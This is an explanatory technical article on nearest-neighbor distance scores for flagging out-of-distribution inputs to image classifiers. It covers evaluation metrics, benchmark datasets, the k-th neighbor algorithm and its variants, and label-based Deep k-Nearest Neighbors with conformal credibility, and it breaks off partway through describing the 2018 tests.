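# Nearest-neighbor distance scores for flagging unfamiliar inputs

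## What an unfamiliar input is and how a detector is judged

A nearest-neighbor distance score measures how far a new input lies from a machine learning model's training examples. It compares lists of numbers that the model computes from the inputs, rather than the raw images or sentences. If even the closest training examples are far away, the input is probably of a kind that the training data did not cover. The wider problem is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition are related fields, and Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) note in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that people use the names interchangeably although the set-ups differ in detail.

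Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and the need for a score is easiest to see there. A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs has two possible outputs, and for a photograph of an aeroplane it still returns one of the two. The network computes one number per training class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive shares that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

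Here $f_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The shares look like probabilities, but the sum runs over the training classes only, so "none of these" never gets a share. The shares also don't reliably even out when the input is meaningless. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise into a handwritten-digit classifier, and the predicted digit received an average probability of 91%.

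The usual remedy is a second number, a familiarity score $S(x)$, together with a threshold $\lambda$. If $S(x) \ge \lambda$, the system accepts the input and uses the classifier's label. Otherwise it abstains, and may refer the input to a person or switch to a safe default. An input is familiar (in-distribution, ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and unfamiliar (out-of-distribution, OOD) if it comes from another one. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), whose paper *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* brought neighbor distance into wide use for this purpose, set the threshold so that a high fraction of familiar data, typically 95%, passes. This requires no examples of unfamiliar inputs, which helps because nobody can list in advance everything a deployed system will meet. At 95%, the system rejects about one familiar input in twenty.

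### Embeddings and post-hoc detectors

In a classifier network, the layers up to and including the penultimate (second-to-last) one form a feature extractor, which turns an input into a list of numbers called an embedding or feature vector. The last layer turns the embedding into logits, one per class. In the CIFAR-10 network of Sun and colleagues, the embedding has 512 numbers, which the last layer reduces to ten logits. The embedding therefore holds more information about the input than the logits do, which is one reason to look for signs of unfamiliarity there.

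Training favors features that help separate the training classes and does not reward others, so a network's features do not capture everything about an input. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that confidently mislabels an airplane because the picture contains features that distinguish cats from dogs. They argue that no score can fully fix this, because training a network only on familiar classes does not push it to learn what distinguishes other things from them.

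A post-hoc detector is added to a trained network without retraining it. According to *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the advantages of these detectors include that they avoid the computation needed for training and work with many network designs. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 post-hoc detectors and grouped them by what they use from the network: the logits, modified activations or weights, the embedding, or both the embedding and the logits. Neighbor-distance detectors use the embedding.

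Two detectors that need only the logits serve as baselines in most comparisons:

- **Maximum softmax probability (MSP)** is the largest of the shares $p_i$, with a low value taken as a sign of unfamiliarity.
- **The energy score** is $\log \sum_j e^{f_j}$, again with low values counting as unfamiliar. (Strictly, this is the negative of the energy.)

The maximum softmax probability depends only on the gaps between logits, so the logits (12, 4, 3) and (9, 1, 0) both give 0.9995. The energy score also depends on the logits' overall level, and is about 12 for the first set and 9 for the second. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) shows the same effect on real images. A familiar photograph and an unfamiliar house number had maximum softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. One pair of images is little evidence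 of how a score performs on average, so the field uses two summary measures.

### FPR95 and AUROC

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. Lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input has a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with a tie counting as half. It does not depend on a choice of threshold. A detector no better than chance gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

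Take ten made-up scores, where higher means more familiar:

| Group | Scores |
|---|---|
| Familiar | 9.1, 8.4, 7.7, 6.0, 3.2 |
| Unfamiliar | 8.0, 4.5, 2.9, 1.6, 0.8 |

With only five familiar inputs, accepting at least 95% of them means accepting all five, so the threshold is 3.2, the lowest familiar score. Two of the five unfamiliar inputs, with scores of 8.0 and 4.5, are also accepted, so FPR95 is 2/5 = 40%. AUROC is the fraction of the 25 familiar-unfamiliar pairs in which the familiar input has the higher score. The familiar scores 9.1 and 8.4 are each higher than all five unfamiliar scores, 7.7 and 6.0 are each higher than four, and 3.2 is higher than three. The total is 21 pairs, so AUROC is 21/25 = 84%.

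FPR95 depends heavily on the least typical familiar inputs. If the familiar score of 3.2 had been 5.0, the threshold would have risen and FPR95 would have halved to 20%, while AUROC would have risen only from 84% to 88%. Real test sets contain thousands of images, so a single score cannot change FPR95 this much, but the lowest-scoring 5% of familiar images still set the threshold. Two detectors with similar AUROC can therefore have quite different FPR95.

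Neither AUROC nor FPR95 reflects how common unfamiliar inputs are in practice. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar and FPR95 is 40%. The detector catches 60 of the 100, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar inputs, or 495, so only about one alarm in nine is correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel cautioned that AUROC is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size.

The meaning of FPR95 also depends on which group counts as positive, and papers differ on this. Sun and colleagues treat familiar inputs as positive, as do Rozumnyi and colleagues, which gives the definition above. Other papers treat unfamiliar inputs as positive. The threshold must then catch 95% of the unfamiliar inputs, and FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs flagged by mistake. In the example above, catching all five unfamiliar inputs means flagging everything up to 8.0, including three of the five familiar inputs,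 so FPR95 is 60% instead of 40%. AUROC is 84% under both conventions.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers do not state which inputs they count as positive, and describe two published FPR figures as different metrics because of this choice. The 2022 version of the OpenOOD benchmark counts familiar inputs as positive, whereas Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, count unfamiliar ones. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by reinforcement learning, also counts unfamiliar inputs as positive and sets its threshold to catch 95% of them.

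If familiar inputs are the positive class, the threshold depends only on familiar data, so an operator could set it before deployment, and it stays the same whatever turns up later. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran such a test on ODIN, a refinement of the softmax baseline, with a network trained on CIFAR-10. With one fixed threshold, the detector accepted as familiar 4.3% of the images from one unfamiliar collection, 11.4% from a second and 50.9% from a third, which consisted of house numbers. An average over the three would hide the high error rate on the third.

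### Near and far inputs, and the usual datasets

CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. CIFAR-100 contains similar photographs of other things, such as apples and bottles. Both come from the same larger pool of images, so they differ in little besides subject. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 images are near unfamiliar inputs. House numbers photographed from the street are far ones, because they differ in both subject and low-level image properties. The ODIN result shows that the house numbers are not always easier to detect, though one would expect them to be.

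Zhang and colleagues group the standard test sets as follows.

| Training data | Classes | Training images | Near test sets | Far test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | CIFAR-100; Tiny ImageNet (objects) | MNIST (handwritten digits); SVHN (house numbers); Textures; Places365 (scenes) |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | CIFAR-10; Tiny ImageNet | The same four |
| ImageNet-1k | 1,000 | 1.2 million | SSB-hard (980 other ImageNet classes); NINCO (64 hand-checked classes) | iNaturalist (plants); Textures; OpenImage-O (varied photographs) |

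*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) still reports results on these same groups of sets. Sun and colleagues used a somewhat different selection for CIFAR-10, which included two other sets, LSUN-C and iSUN, so their averages are not directly comparable with those from OpenOOD.

The labels "near" and "far" mean different things for different datasets. For the CIFAR datasets, they describe the content of the images. ImageNet-1k covers so many subjects that Zhang and colleagues could not separate near from far by content, so they sorted the test sets by how difficult they were for detectors. Detectors therefore do worse on the near ImageNet sets by definition. With CIFAR, the near sets can be easier than the far ones. For a CIFAR-100 network, maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 80.3% on the near sets and 77.8% on the far ones.

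Most tests count an input as unfamiliar if it belongs to none of the classifier's classes. A blurred photograph of a dog comes from a shifted distribution, but a classifier with a dog class should still recognize it, and Zhang and colleagues count it as familiar. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) defines an image as unfamiliar to an ImageNet-1k classifier if it shows no object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background.

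Many test images don't meet that definition. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each popular test set and found a training class in 41.6% of the clear cases from SSB-hard and 25.6% of those from Textures, against 2.5% for the iNaturalist plants and 4.9% for OpenImage-O. A perfect detector that accepts 95% of familiar images would thus have an FPR95 of about 40% on SSB-hard, entirely because of wrong labels. These labels also penalize better networks, which are more likely to recognize a training class in the background, such as an orange in a photograph of a bat. To avoid this, Bitterwolf and colleagues built the NINCO test set and checked each of its 5,879 images by hand.

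The task is still hard when the labels are clean. Rozumnyi and colleagues identified 655 ImageNet-1k validation images that carry a training label but show something else. Human checkers had once accepted these images as members of a training class, and every combination of classifier and detector the researchers tried had an FPR95 of at least 51% on them.

### Unfamiliar, or familiar and probably wrong

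A system may have good reason to abstain on an input that is perfectly familiar. A blurry animal that could be a cat or a dog belongs to the training distribution, and the classifier may well get it wrong. An aeroplane does not belong, and any label will be wrong. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, worked out the best possible rule when both kinds of input occur. Leaving aside inputs that never occur among familiar data, which it always rejects, the rule is to abstain when

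$$a\,\bigl(1 - \max_y P_{\text{in}}(y \mid x)\bigr) + b\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > c$$

The term after $a$ is the chance that even the best label is wrong if the input is familiar. The term after $b$ compares how often such an input occurs among unfamiliar and among familiar data. The constants reflect how serious each kind of mistake is. The rule depends only on the chance of error when $b = 0$, and only on unfamiliarity when $a = 0$. A large value of either term can justify abstaining, so a score that tracks only one of them will miss cases. The rule is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows $P_{\text{out}}$ in advance.

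*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) treats correct and incorrect predictions on familiar inputs as separate groups. If a detector gives a low score to a familiar image that the classifier mislabels, an OOD benchmark penalizes the detector, but the low score helps a user who only wants to avoid wrong labels.

Making a network better at detecting unfamiliar inputs can make it worse at detecting its own errors. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on CIFAR-100, one of them with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. CutMix made handwritten digits easier to detect as unfamiliar, but it made the network's confidence a worse guide to its errors. They recommend using two scores, each with its own threshold, and accepting a prediction only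 if it passes both. Adding the OOD score helped clearly with far inputs and only marginally with near ones.

*Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) reports a similar conflict in fetal ultrasound. Networks trained to recognize the scanner detected unfamiliar images better than networks trained to recognize the anatomical plane, but they were worse at indicating when to withhold a judgment about the plane. The researchers had expected networks that were better at one to be better at the other.

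Distance scores most directly measure unfamiliarity. Using them to predict errors as well requires the further assumption, which *Know When to Abstain* (2025) states explicitly, that inputs farther from the training data are more likely to be misclassified. This is plausible for the aeroplane but much less so for the blurry animal, whose embedding may lie close to those of many training cats and many training dogs.

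## The distance to the k-th nearest training example

Sun and colleagues score an input by the distance from its embedding to the k-th closest training embedding. If that distance is small, the network has mapped at least k training examples to almost the same place as the input. The method fits no model to the embeddings and uses no class labels, so the detector consists only of a stored list of vectors, k and a threshold.

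### The algorithm

Write $\phi(x)$ for the embedding of an input $x$. The first three steps happen once, after training:

1. Run every training example $x_i$ through the network and read off its embedding $\phi(x_i)$.
2. Divide each embedding by its own length, $z_i = \phi(x_i)/\lVert \phi(x_i) \rVert_2$, so that only its direction remains. (A later section explains why the lengths do harm.)
3. Store the results $z_1, \dots, z_n$. These vectors form the bank. For the CIFAR-10 network it holds 50,000 vectors of 512 numbers each.

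The other three steps run for each new input $x^*$:

4. Compute its normalized embedding $z^*$ in the same way.
5. Compute the Euclidean distance from $z^*$ to every vector in the bank, and sort the bank from closest to farthest. Call the k-th vector in this order $z_{(k)}$.
6. Take the distance to that vector and compare it with the threshold:

$$r_k(z^*) = \lVert z^* - z_{(k)} \rVert_2, \qquad \text{accept if } -r_k(z^*) \ge \lambda$$

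The minus sign turns a distance into a familiarity score, so the threshold $\lambda$ is negative. It is often easier to think of $-\lambda$, the largest distance the detector accepts.

After step 2 every embedding lies on a sphere of radius one, so no two can be more than 2 apart. The distance between two of them depends only on the angle $\theta$ between their directions:

$$\lVert u - v \rVert_2 = 2\sin(\theta/2), \qquad \lVert u - v \rVert_2^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

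Sorting by Euclidean distance therefore gives the same order as sorting by cosine similarity, which many software libraries use instead.

When embeddings have two numbers, the sphere is a circle and we can do the calculation by hand. Suppose the bank holds six points, at 0, 5, 10, 20, 90 and 95 degrees, and k is 3. Two new inputs arrive, at 12 and 50 degrees.

| New input | Angles to the stored points, sorted | Third-smallest angle | $r_3$ |
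|---|---|---|---|
| 12° | 2°, 7°, 8°, 12°, 78°, 83° | 8° | 0.14 |
| 50° | 30°, 40°, 40°, 45°, 45°, 50° | 40° | 0.68 |

If the detector accepts distances up to 0.30, for example, it accepts the first input and flags the second. The input at 50 degrees falls between two groups of stored points. A detector using the distance to the average direction of all six points, about 34 degrees, would rank the two inputs the other way round, because 50 is closer to 34 than 12 is. Neighbor distance avoids this mistake even if no one has identified the two groups.

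### Setting the threshold

Setting the threshold requires only familiar inputs, and the safest ones to use are in neither the bank nor the network's training data. With 1,000 such inputs, one computes the k-th neighbor distance of each and takes the 950th smallest as the largest acceptable distance. The share of familiar inputs that later pass will vary slightly with the 1,000 inputs used, but will typically be within about 0.7 percentage points of 95%.

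If distances among the stored vectors are used in place of held-out data, each stored vector counts as its own nearest neighbor, at distance zero, unless it is excluded. In the example above, the third neighbor of the point at 5 degrees is 5 degrees away, at a distance of 0.09, if the point counts as its own first neighbor, and 15 degrees away, at 0.26, if it does not. With k = 1, counting the vector itself gives every stored vector a distance of zero, so the detector will reject practically everything new. *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bahri, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this by using the (k+1)-th distance for a vector that is in the bank, which equals the k-th distance after removing that vector.

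Even after the correction, a threshold based on the bank tends to be too strict, so the detector rejects familiar inputs more often than planned. This happens because the network was trained on the examples in the bank, and their embeddings tend to form tighter groups than those of new examples from the same distribution.

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) give a rough idea of the size of the effect in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. They trained classifiers on simulated radar images with heavy random noise added, then used the distances within a reference set of such images to set a threshold that would reject 1% of them. Across four networks, the thresholds rejected between 1.0% and 1.7% of 10,000 other noisy images. Part of the excess may come from the viewing angle, which was slightly steeper in the new images. But the gap could be larger for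 an ordinary network, because these networks saw fresh noise on every image each time during training, which makes examples harder to memorize.

In the same experiment, Rainey and colleagues also tested the simulated images without the added noise. More than half of these were clean versions of training images. The networks classified 91% to 99% of the clean images correctly, but with k = 1 the detector flagged 48% to 92% of them as unfamiliar because its reference set held only noisy images. The bank and the held-out data should therefore resemble the deployed system's ordinary inputs, even in ways that make no difference to the classifier.

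A threshold is also valid only for one bank and one value of k, because adding vectors to the bank can only shorten the k-th neighbor distance and raising k can only lengthen it.

### Variants of the score

Many detectors use the mean of the distances to the k nearest neighbors instead of the k-th distance. The two scores can give different results when an input lies close to a group with fewer than k members. A third input in the example, at 92 degrees, has two stored points almost next to it, but its third neighbor is 72 degrees away.

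| New input | Distances to the three nearest | k-th distance | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12° | 0.03, 0.12, 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 50° | 0.52, 0.68, 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 92° | 0.03, 0.05, 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.42 |

The input at 92 degrees is the least familiar of the three by the k-th distance, but the one at 50 degrees is the least familiar by the mean. Which is right depends on whether two training examples are enough to make a kind of input familiar, which has to be decided when choosing k. Most groups in real banks have many more than two examples. Sun and colleagues compared the two versions on ImageNet, using the best k for each, and found that their average results over four test collections were on par. They preferred the k-th distance because it is easier to analyze mathematically.

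Another variant searches only the training examples of the class that the classifier predicts. Suppose the four points from 0 to 20 degrees belong to one class and the two at 90 and 95 degrees belong to another, with k = 2. If the classifier assigns the input at 12 degrees to the first class, the distance is 0.12. If it wrongly assigns the same input to the second class, the distance is 1.33. This variant therefore also responds to some of the classifier's errors, which makes it similar to the label-based scores in the next section.

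The local outlier factor, a method from 2000, uses the same distances to compare the density around a point with the density around its neighbors. It estimates density as roughly the inverse of the mean distance to the k nearest neighbors, then divides the neighbors' average density by the point's own. A value near 1 means that the point is about as crowded as its neighbors, and a much larger value means that it is unusually isolated for its surroundings.

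The difference matters when some classes form tighter groups than others. Suppose members of one class are typically 0.05 from their neighbors and members of another are typically 0.25 from theirs. A new input that is 0.20 from its neighbors gets the same neighbor-distance score near either class, but its local outlier factor would be about 4 near the tight class and about 0.8 near the loose one. This adjustment could plausibly help, since a single distance threshold ignores how tightly each class is grouped.

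### Comparison with other detectors that assume no distribution

The adjustment did not help in the test by Sun and colleagues. They compared neighbor distance with five older outlier detectors, all using the same CIFAR-10 embeddings. The network was trained with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls the embeddings of images in the same class together. The results are percentages averaged over the unfamiliar test collections.

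| Detector | How it works | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-th neighbor distance | Distance to the k-th closest stored embedding | 11.07 | 97.93 |
| Principal component analysis | Looks for large values in directions where training data vary little | 37.26 | 83.13 |
| Local outlier factor | Compares a point's density with that of its neighbors | 40.06 | 93.47 |
| One-class support vector machine | Draws a boundary around the dense part of the training data | 52.27 | 65.16 |
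| Isolation forest | Counts how few random splits separate a point from the rest | 65.49 | 76.98 |
| LODA | Combines many weak detectors based on histograms | 76.38 | 62.59 |

The local outlier factor and neighbor distance both used 50 neighbors on CIFAR-10, so the number of neighbors does not explain the gap between them. The likelier cause is the local outlier factor's division by the neighbors' density. An unfamiliar input can be far from its nearest stored embeddings and still get an ordinary score if those embeddings are about as far from their own neighbors. Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation. The two detectors are much closer in AUROC than in FPR95, which suggests that the local outlier factor ranks most inputs well and has trouble mainly with the least typical familiar images, which set the threshold.

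The reported margins may somewhat overstate the method's advantage over the other four detectors. Sun and colleagues chose k from ten candidates using a validation procedure, but they list only one setting for each of the other detectors and don't describe searching for a better one. For example, the setting for the one-class support vector machine allowed up to half of the training data to fall outside the boundary, which seems unsuitable for a detector that should accept 95% of familiar inputs.

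Bahri and colleagues had made a similar comparison a year earlier, with smaller networks. They ran neighbor distance, a one-class support vector machine and an isolation forest on the same layers, for 31 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. Neighbor distance, on networks trained with slightly softened class labels, had a higher AUROC than the support vector machine on all 31 pairs and than the isolation forest on 29. In the other two pairs, the unfamiliar inputs were house numbers. For a CIFAR-10 network, neighbor distance had an AUROC of 38% on these inputs, which is worse than chance, while the isolation forest had 68%. These experiments support the earlier ranking of the three methods, but not for every kind of unfamiliar input.

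### Where the score comes from

The idea is older than deep learning. Knorr and Ng (1998), in *Algorithms for Mining Distance-Based Outliers in Large Datasets*, called an object an outlier if at least a fraction $p$ of the dataset lies farther than a distance $D$ from it. They wanted a definition that would work without knowing the distribution of the data and with more than one or two attributes. For normally distributed data, setting $p = 0.9988$ and $D = 0.13$ standard deviations picks out the same points as the usual rule, which flags points three or more standard deviations from the mean.

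Knorr and Ng tried the definition on ice hockey statistics. The player Alexander Mogilny stood out on five attributes taken together but was not extreme on any one of them, so a method that checks one attribute at a time would have missed him.

The user had to find a suitable $D$ by trial and error, and the definition did not rank the outliers. Ramaswamy, Rastogi and Shim, in *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets* (2000), removed both drawbacks by ranking every point by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbor and reporting the top few. That distance is $r_k$, although they computed it within a single dataset, not between test and training data.

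The k-th neighbor distance of an input exceeds $D$ exactly when fewer than k stored points lie within $D$ of it. With a bank of 50,000 and k = 50, at least 49,951 of the stored points, or 99.9%, are then farther away than $D$. The decision rule of Sun and colleagues is therefore the 1998 definition applied to normalized embeddings, with $D$ set by the 95% rule instead of by trial and error.

Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020), in *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, applied the score to embeddings from deep networks. Their detector, DN2, embedded images with a network already trained on ImageNet and scored each test image by its mean squared distance to the k nearest training images, without normalizing the embeddings. In the main test, one class of CIFAR-10 counted as normal and the other nine as anomalies. DN2 had an average AUROC of 92.5%, compared with 90.1% for the best of the specially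 trained networks in the comparison. It could detect anomalies well with as few as ten normal images.

Some of the stored examples in any bank may themselves be anomalous, in which case a new anomaly of the same kind will have close neighbors and go unflagged. Bergman and colleagues address this by computing each stored image's distance to the others and discarding the half with the largest distances before using the bank. This made DN2 considerably more robust to contaminated training data, although it is wasteful and could remove rare but legitimate examples.

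### Was the 2022 paper the first?

Sun and colleagues describe their study as the first to explore and demonstrate nearest-neighbor distance for OOD detection. They cite Bergman and colleagues but classify that work as anomaly detection, where all normal data come from one class and there are no classifier predictions to protect.

That distinction is only partly sound. Bergman and colleagues also tested DN2 with all classes but one treated as normal, without giving it class labels. DN2 did much worse there, with an AUROC of 71.7% on CIFAR-10, but it still beat the rival method's 61.7%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels* (2021) also used DN2 as a baseline on familiar data with several classes. Neither test involved a classifier for the familiar classes, so the task was arguably still different.

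Sun and colleagues' claim to be first does not hold as worded, because Bahri and colleagues had already used a nearest-neighbor distance for OOD detection in a February 2021 paper, which Sun and colleagues do not cite. Bahri and colleagues train a classifier on several classes and score a new input by the distance from its embedding to the nearest training embedding. Their score differs from Sun and colleagues' in that it uses k = 1, does not normalize the embeddings, and combines several layers of the network by dividing each layer's distance by its average over the training data and then taking the mean.

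Bahri and colleagues got excellent results on simple images. With a network trained on pictures of clothing, neighbor distance separated handwritten digits with an AUROC of 99.7%, compared with 69.7% for maximum softmax probability. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, it separated CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 59.8%, below the softmax baseline's 63.3%. Sun and colleagues showed that the method works on standard benchmarks, including ImageNet, with normalized embeddings and larger networks. They report an AUROC of 95.5% on house numbers, where the earlier CIFAR-10 network had done worse than chance, but the two set-ups differ too much to credit the improvement to normalization alone.

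### One name for several scores

Papers now routinely include a baseline called "KNN" and cite the 2022 paper for it, but they do not all compute it the same way. Papers with this baseline include *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026), *MahaVar* (2026), *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) and *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for networks that predict the properties of materials.

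| Paper | Distance used | Normalized? | Limits on the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MOOD* | Mean of k, with k = 20 or 50 | Yes | None stated |
| *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization* | Mean of k | In the cosine version only | Predicted class only, in one version |
| *MahaVar* | k-th, as cosine distance | Yes | A sample of the training data |
| *Don't Collapse Your Features* | k-th, as cosine distance | Yes, through the cosine | None stated |

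Some of these differences do not affect the results. Cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance between normalized vectors, so the k-th distance ranks inputs identically with either distance, and AUROC and FPR95 do not change. For the same reason, the separate "Cosine" detector in *MOOD*, which takes the highest cosine similarity to any training embedding, is equivalent to the normalized neighbor distance with k = 1.

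The equivalence does not hold when distances are averaged. Suppose one input has neighbors at distances 0.1 and 0.9, and another has both at 0.6. The mean Euclidean distance is 0.5 for the first and 0.6 for the second, so the second looks less familiar. The mean cosine distances are 0.205 and 0.18, which reverses the order. Such cases are probably too rare to change a benchmark result much, since averaging itself made little difference in the ImageNet comparison.

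Leaving out normalization, as the Euclidean version in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization* does, matters more because the lengths of the embeddings then affect the distances and can change how the inputs rank.

Published results for "KNN" differ even for the same network design. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with ordinary classification training, Sun and colleagues report an FPR95 of 54.7%, averaged over plants, two collections of scenes, and textures. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) reports 64.1% for the same design and the same four sources of test images. The difference could come from normalization, averaging, the choice of k or the trained weights, and the published figures are not enough to determine which. *Catalyst*'s main result for this baseline is that multiplying the score by a second signal from the network lowers FPR95 to 31.1%. That is still well below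 54.7%, but the improvement measured from Sun and colleagues' figure would be about a quarter smaller than the one *Catalyst* reports.

The AUROC figures also need care. *DAVIS* (2026), whose first author is also Hassan, reports almost the same FPR95 for "KNN" on ResNet-50 as *Catalyst* (64.2% compared with 64.1%), but an AUROC of 81.8% instead of 95.6%. The two papers average over somewhat different test collections, but that hardly explains a gap of 14 points. An FPR95 of 64% also limits AUROC. The 5% of familiar inputs below the threshold all score lower than the 64% of unfamiliar inputs that pass, so at least 3.2% of all pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input are in the wrong order, and AUROC cannot exceed 96.8%. An AUROC of 95.6% would require nearly every other pair to be in the right order, so 81.8% is much more believable.

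## Agreement among the neighbors' labels

The k-th neighbor distance does not depend on the neighbors' classes. An older approach uses their labels to check whether the training data support a prediction. If a network labels an image "cat", the prediction is well supported when the closest training examples are nearly all cats and poorly supported when they are a mixture of cats, dogs and horses. One possible reason for such a mixture is that the input is unfamiliar.

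*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) turned this idea into a classifier that also rates its own predictions. The classifier searches for neighbors at every layer of a trained network and predicts from their labels instead of the softmax output. Accuracy barely changed, going from 99.2% to 99.1% on handwritten digits and from 90.6% to 90.9% on house numbers.

### Counting labels at every layer

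The method needs a labeled bank for each layer and a calibration set, which consists of labeled familiar examples that are in neither the training data nor the bank. For a new input $x$, it works as follows:

1. Run $x$ through the network and record the output of each of its $L$ layers.
2. At each layer $\lambda$, find the k training examples with the most similar outputs, using cosine similarity and a hashing method that speeds up the search. Collect their labels in a list $\Omega_\lambda$.
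3. For each class $j$, count the neighbors at all layers whose label is not $j$. This count is the nonconformity of $x$ with class $j$:

$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{L} \bigl|\{\, i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j \,\}\bigr|$$

4. Compare the count with the set $A$ of counts for the calibration examples, each computed for the example's true class. The p-value of class $j$ is the share of calibration examples with at least as many disagreeing neighbors:

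$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \ge \alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}$$

5. Predict the class with the largest p-value. That p-value is the prediction's credibility, and one minus the second-largest p-value is its confidence.

Take a network with three layers and three classes, with k = 5, so that each input has 15 neighbors in total. Suppose the calibration set has 20 examples with these counts:

| Disagreeing neighbors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 13 |
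|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration examples | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two new inputs are a photograph of a cat and one of an aeroplane. The middle columns show how many of the five neighbors at each layer have the given label.

| Input | Class | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Disagreeing, of 15 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 7/20 = 35% |
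| Cat | Dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 13 | 1/20 = 5% |
| Cat | Horse | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0/20 = 0% |
| Aeroplane | Cat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 1/20 = 5% |
| Aeroplane | Dog | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 2/20 = 10% |
| Aeroplane | Horse | 1 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 1/20 = 5% |

The method labels the cat correctly, with a credibility of 35%. It labels the aeroplane "dog", with a credibility of 10%. Its confidence is 95% in both cases, because confidence depends only on how badly the runner-up class fits, and for the aeroplane every class fits badly. Credibility is therefore the number to use for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

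### What the p-value guarantees

Comparing a new score with the scores of a calibration set is a form of conformal prediction, a general method for attaching error rates to the output of almost any classifier. Gammerman and Vovk (2008), in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, define confidence and credibility in the same way. In one example, a system misread a handwritten 6 as a 4 with 98.9% confidence but 1.4% credibility. They note that a system trained on digits will give very low credibility to a letter, but will also give low credibility to an unusually written digit.

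A detector that flags every input with a credibility of 5% or less is guaranteed to flag at most about 5% of familiar inputs, provided that a new familiar input and the $n$ calibration examples are exchangeable. This means that every ordering of them is equally likely, as it is when they are independent draws from the same distribution. The new input's nonconformity with its true class is then equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ values, apart from ties, so the chance that it is among the $m$ largest is at most $m/(n+1)$. The p-value of the true class is therefore 5% or less for at most about 5% of familiar inputs. The same limit applies to credibility, because credibility is the largest p-value of any class and so is never lower than that of the true class.

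The bound is approximate because Papernot and McDaniel's formula leaves out the new input. Gammerman and Vovk include it, which adds one to both the numerator and the denominator and makes the bound exact. In the example above, this would raise the cat's credibility from 7/20 to 8/21, or 38%. With those 20 calibration examples, flagging at 5% without the correction could reject up to 2/21 of familiar inputs, or 9.5%. With 750 calibration examples, the limit is 5.06%, so the correction hardly matters.

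The bound also holds only on average over calibration sets, so the actual false-alarm rate varies slightly from one set to another, as it does with a distance threshold. If the familiar inputs change after calibration, for instance because a camera is replaced, exchangeability fails and the bound no longer applies.

No similar guarantee exists for unfamiliar inputs. A detector that gave every input a random nonconformity score would satisfy the bound, but it would flag only 5% of unfamiliar inputs. The detection rate depends on the distribution of unfamiliar inputs (*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2026), and a calibration set of familiar examples contains no information about that distribution.

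The same calibration works with the k-th neighbor distance as the nonconformity score, so the bound is not an advantage of counting labels. Taking the 950th smallest of 1,000 held-out distances as the limit, as described earlier, is in effect a conformal test with an expected false-alarm rate of at most 51/1,001, or 5.1%. Labels and distances can differ only in how many unfamiliar inputs they catch at a given false-alarm rate.

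### The 2018 tests

Papernot and McDaniel tested credibility on two kinds of unusual input, inputs from another dataset and the familiar test images rotated by 45 degrees, using k = 75 and 750 calibration examples. They compared mean credibility with the underlying network's mean softmax confidence, where softmax confidence is the maximum softmax probability for each input.

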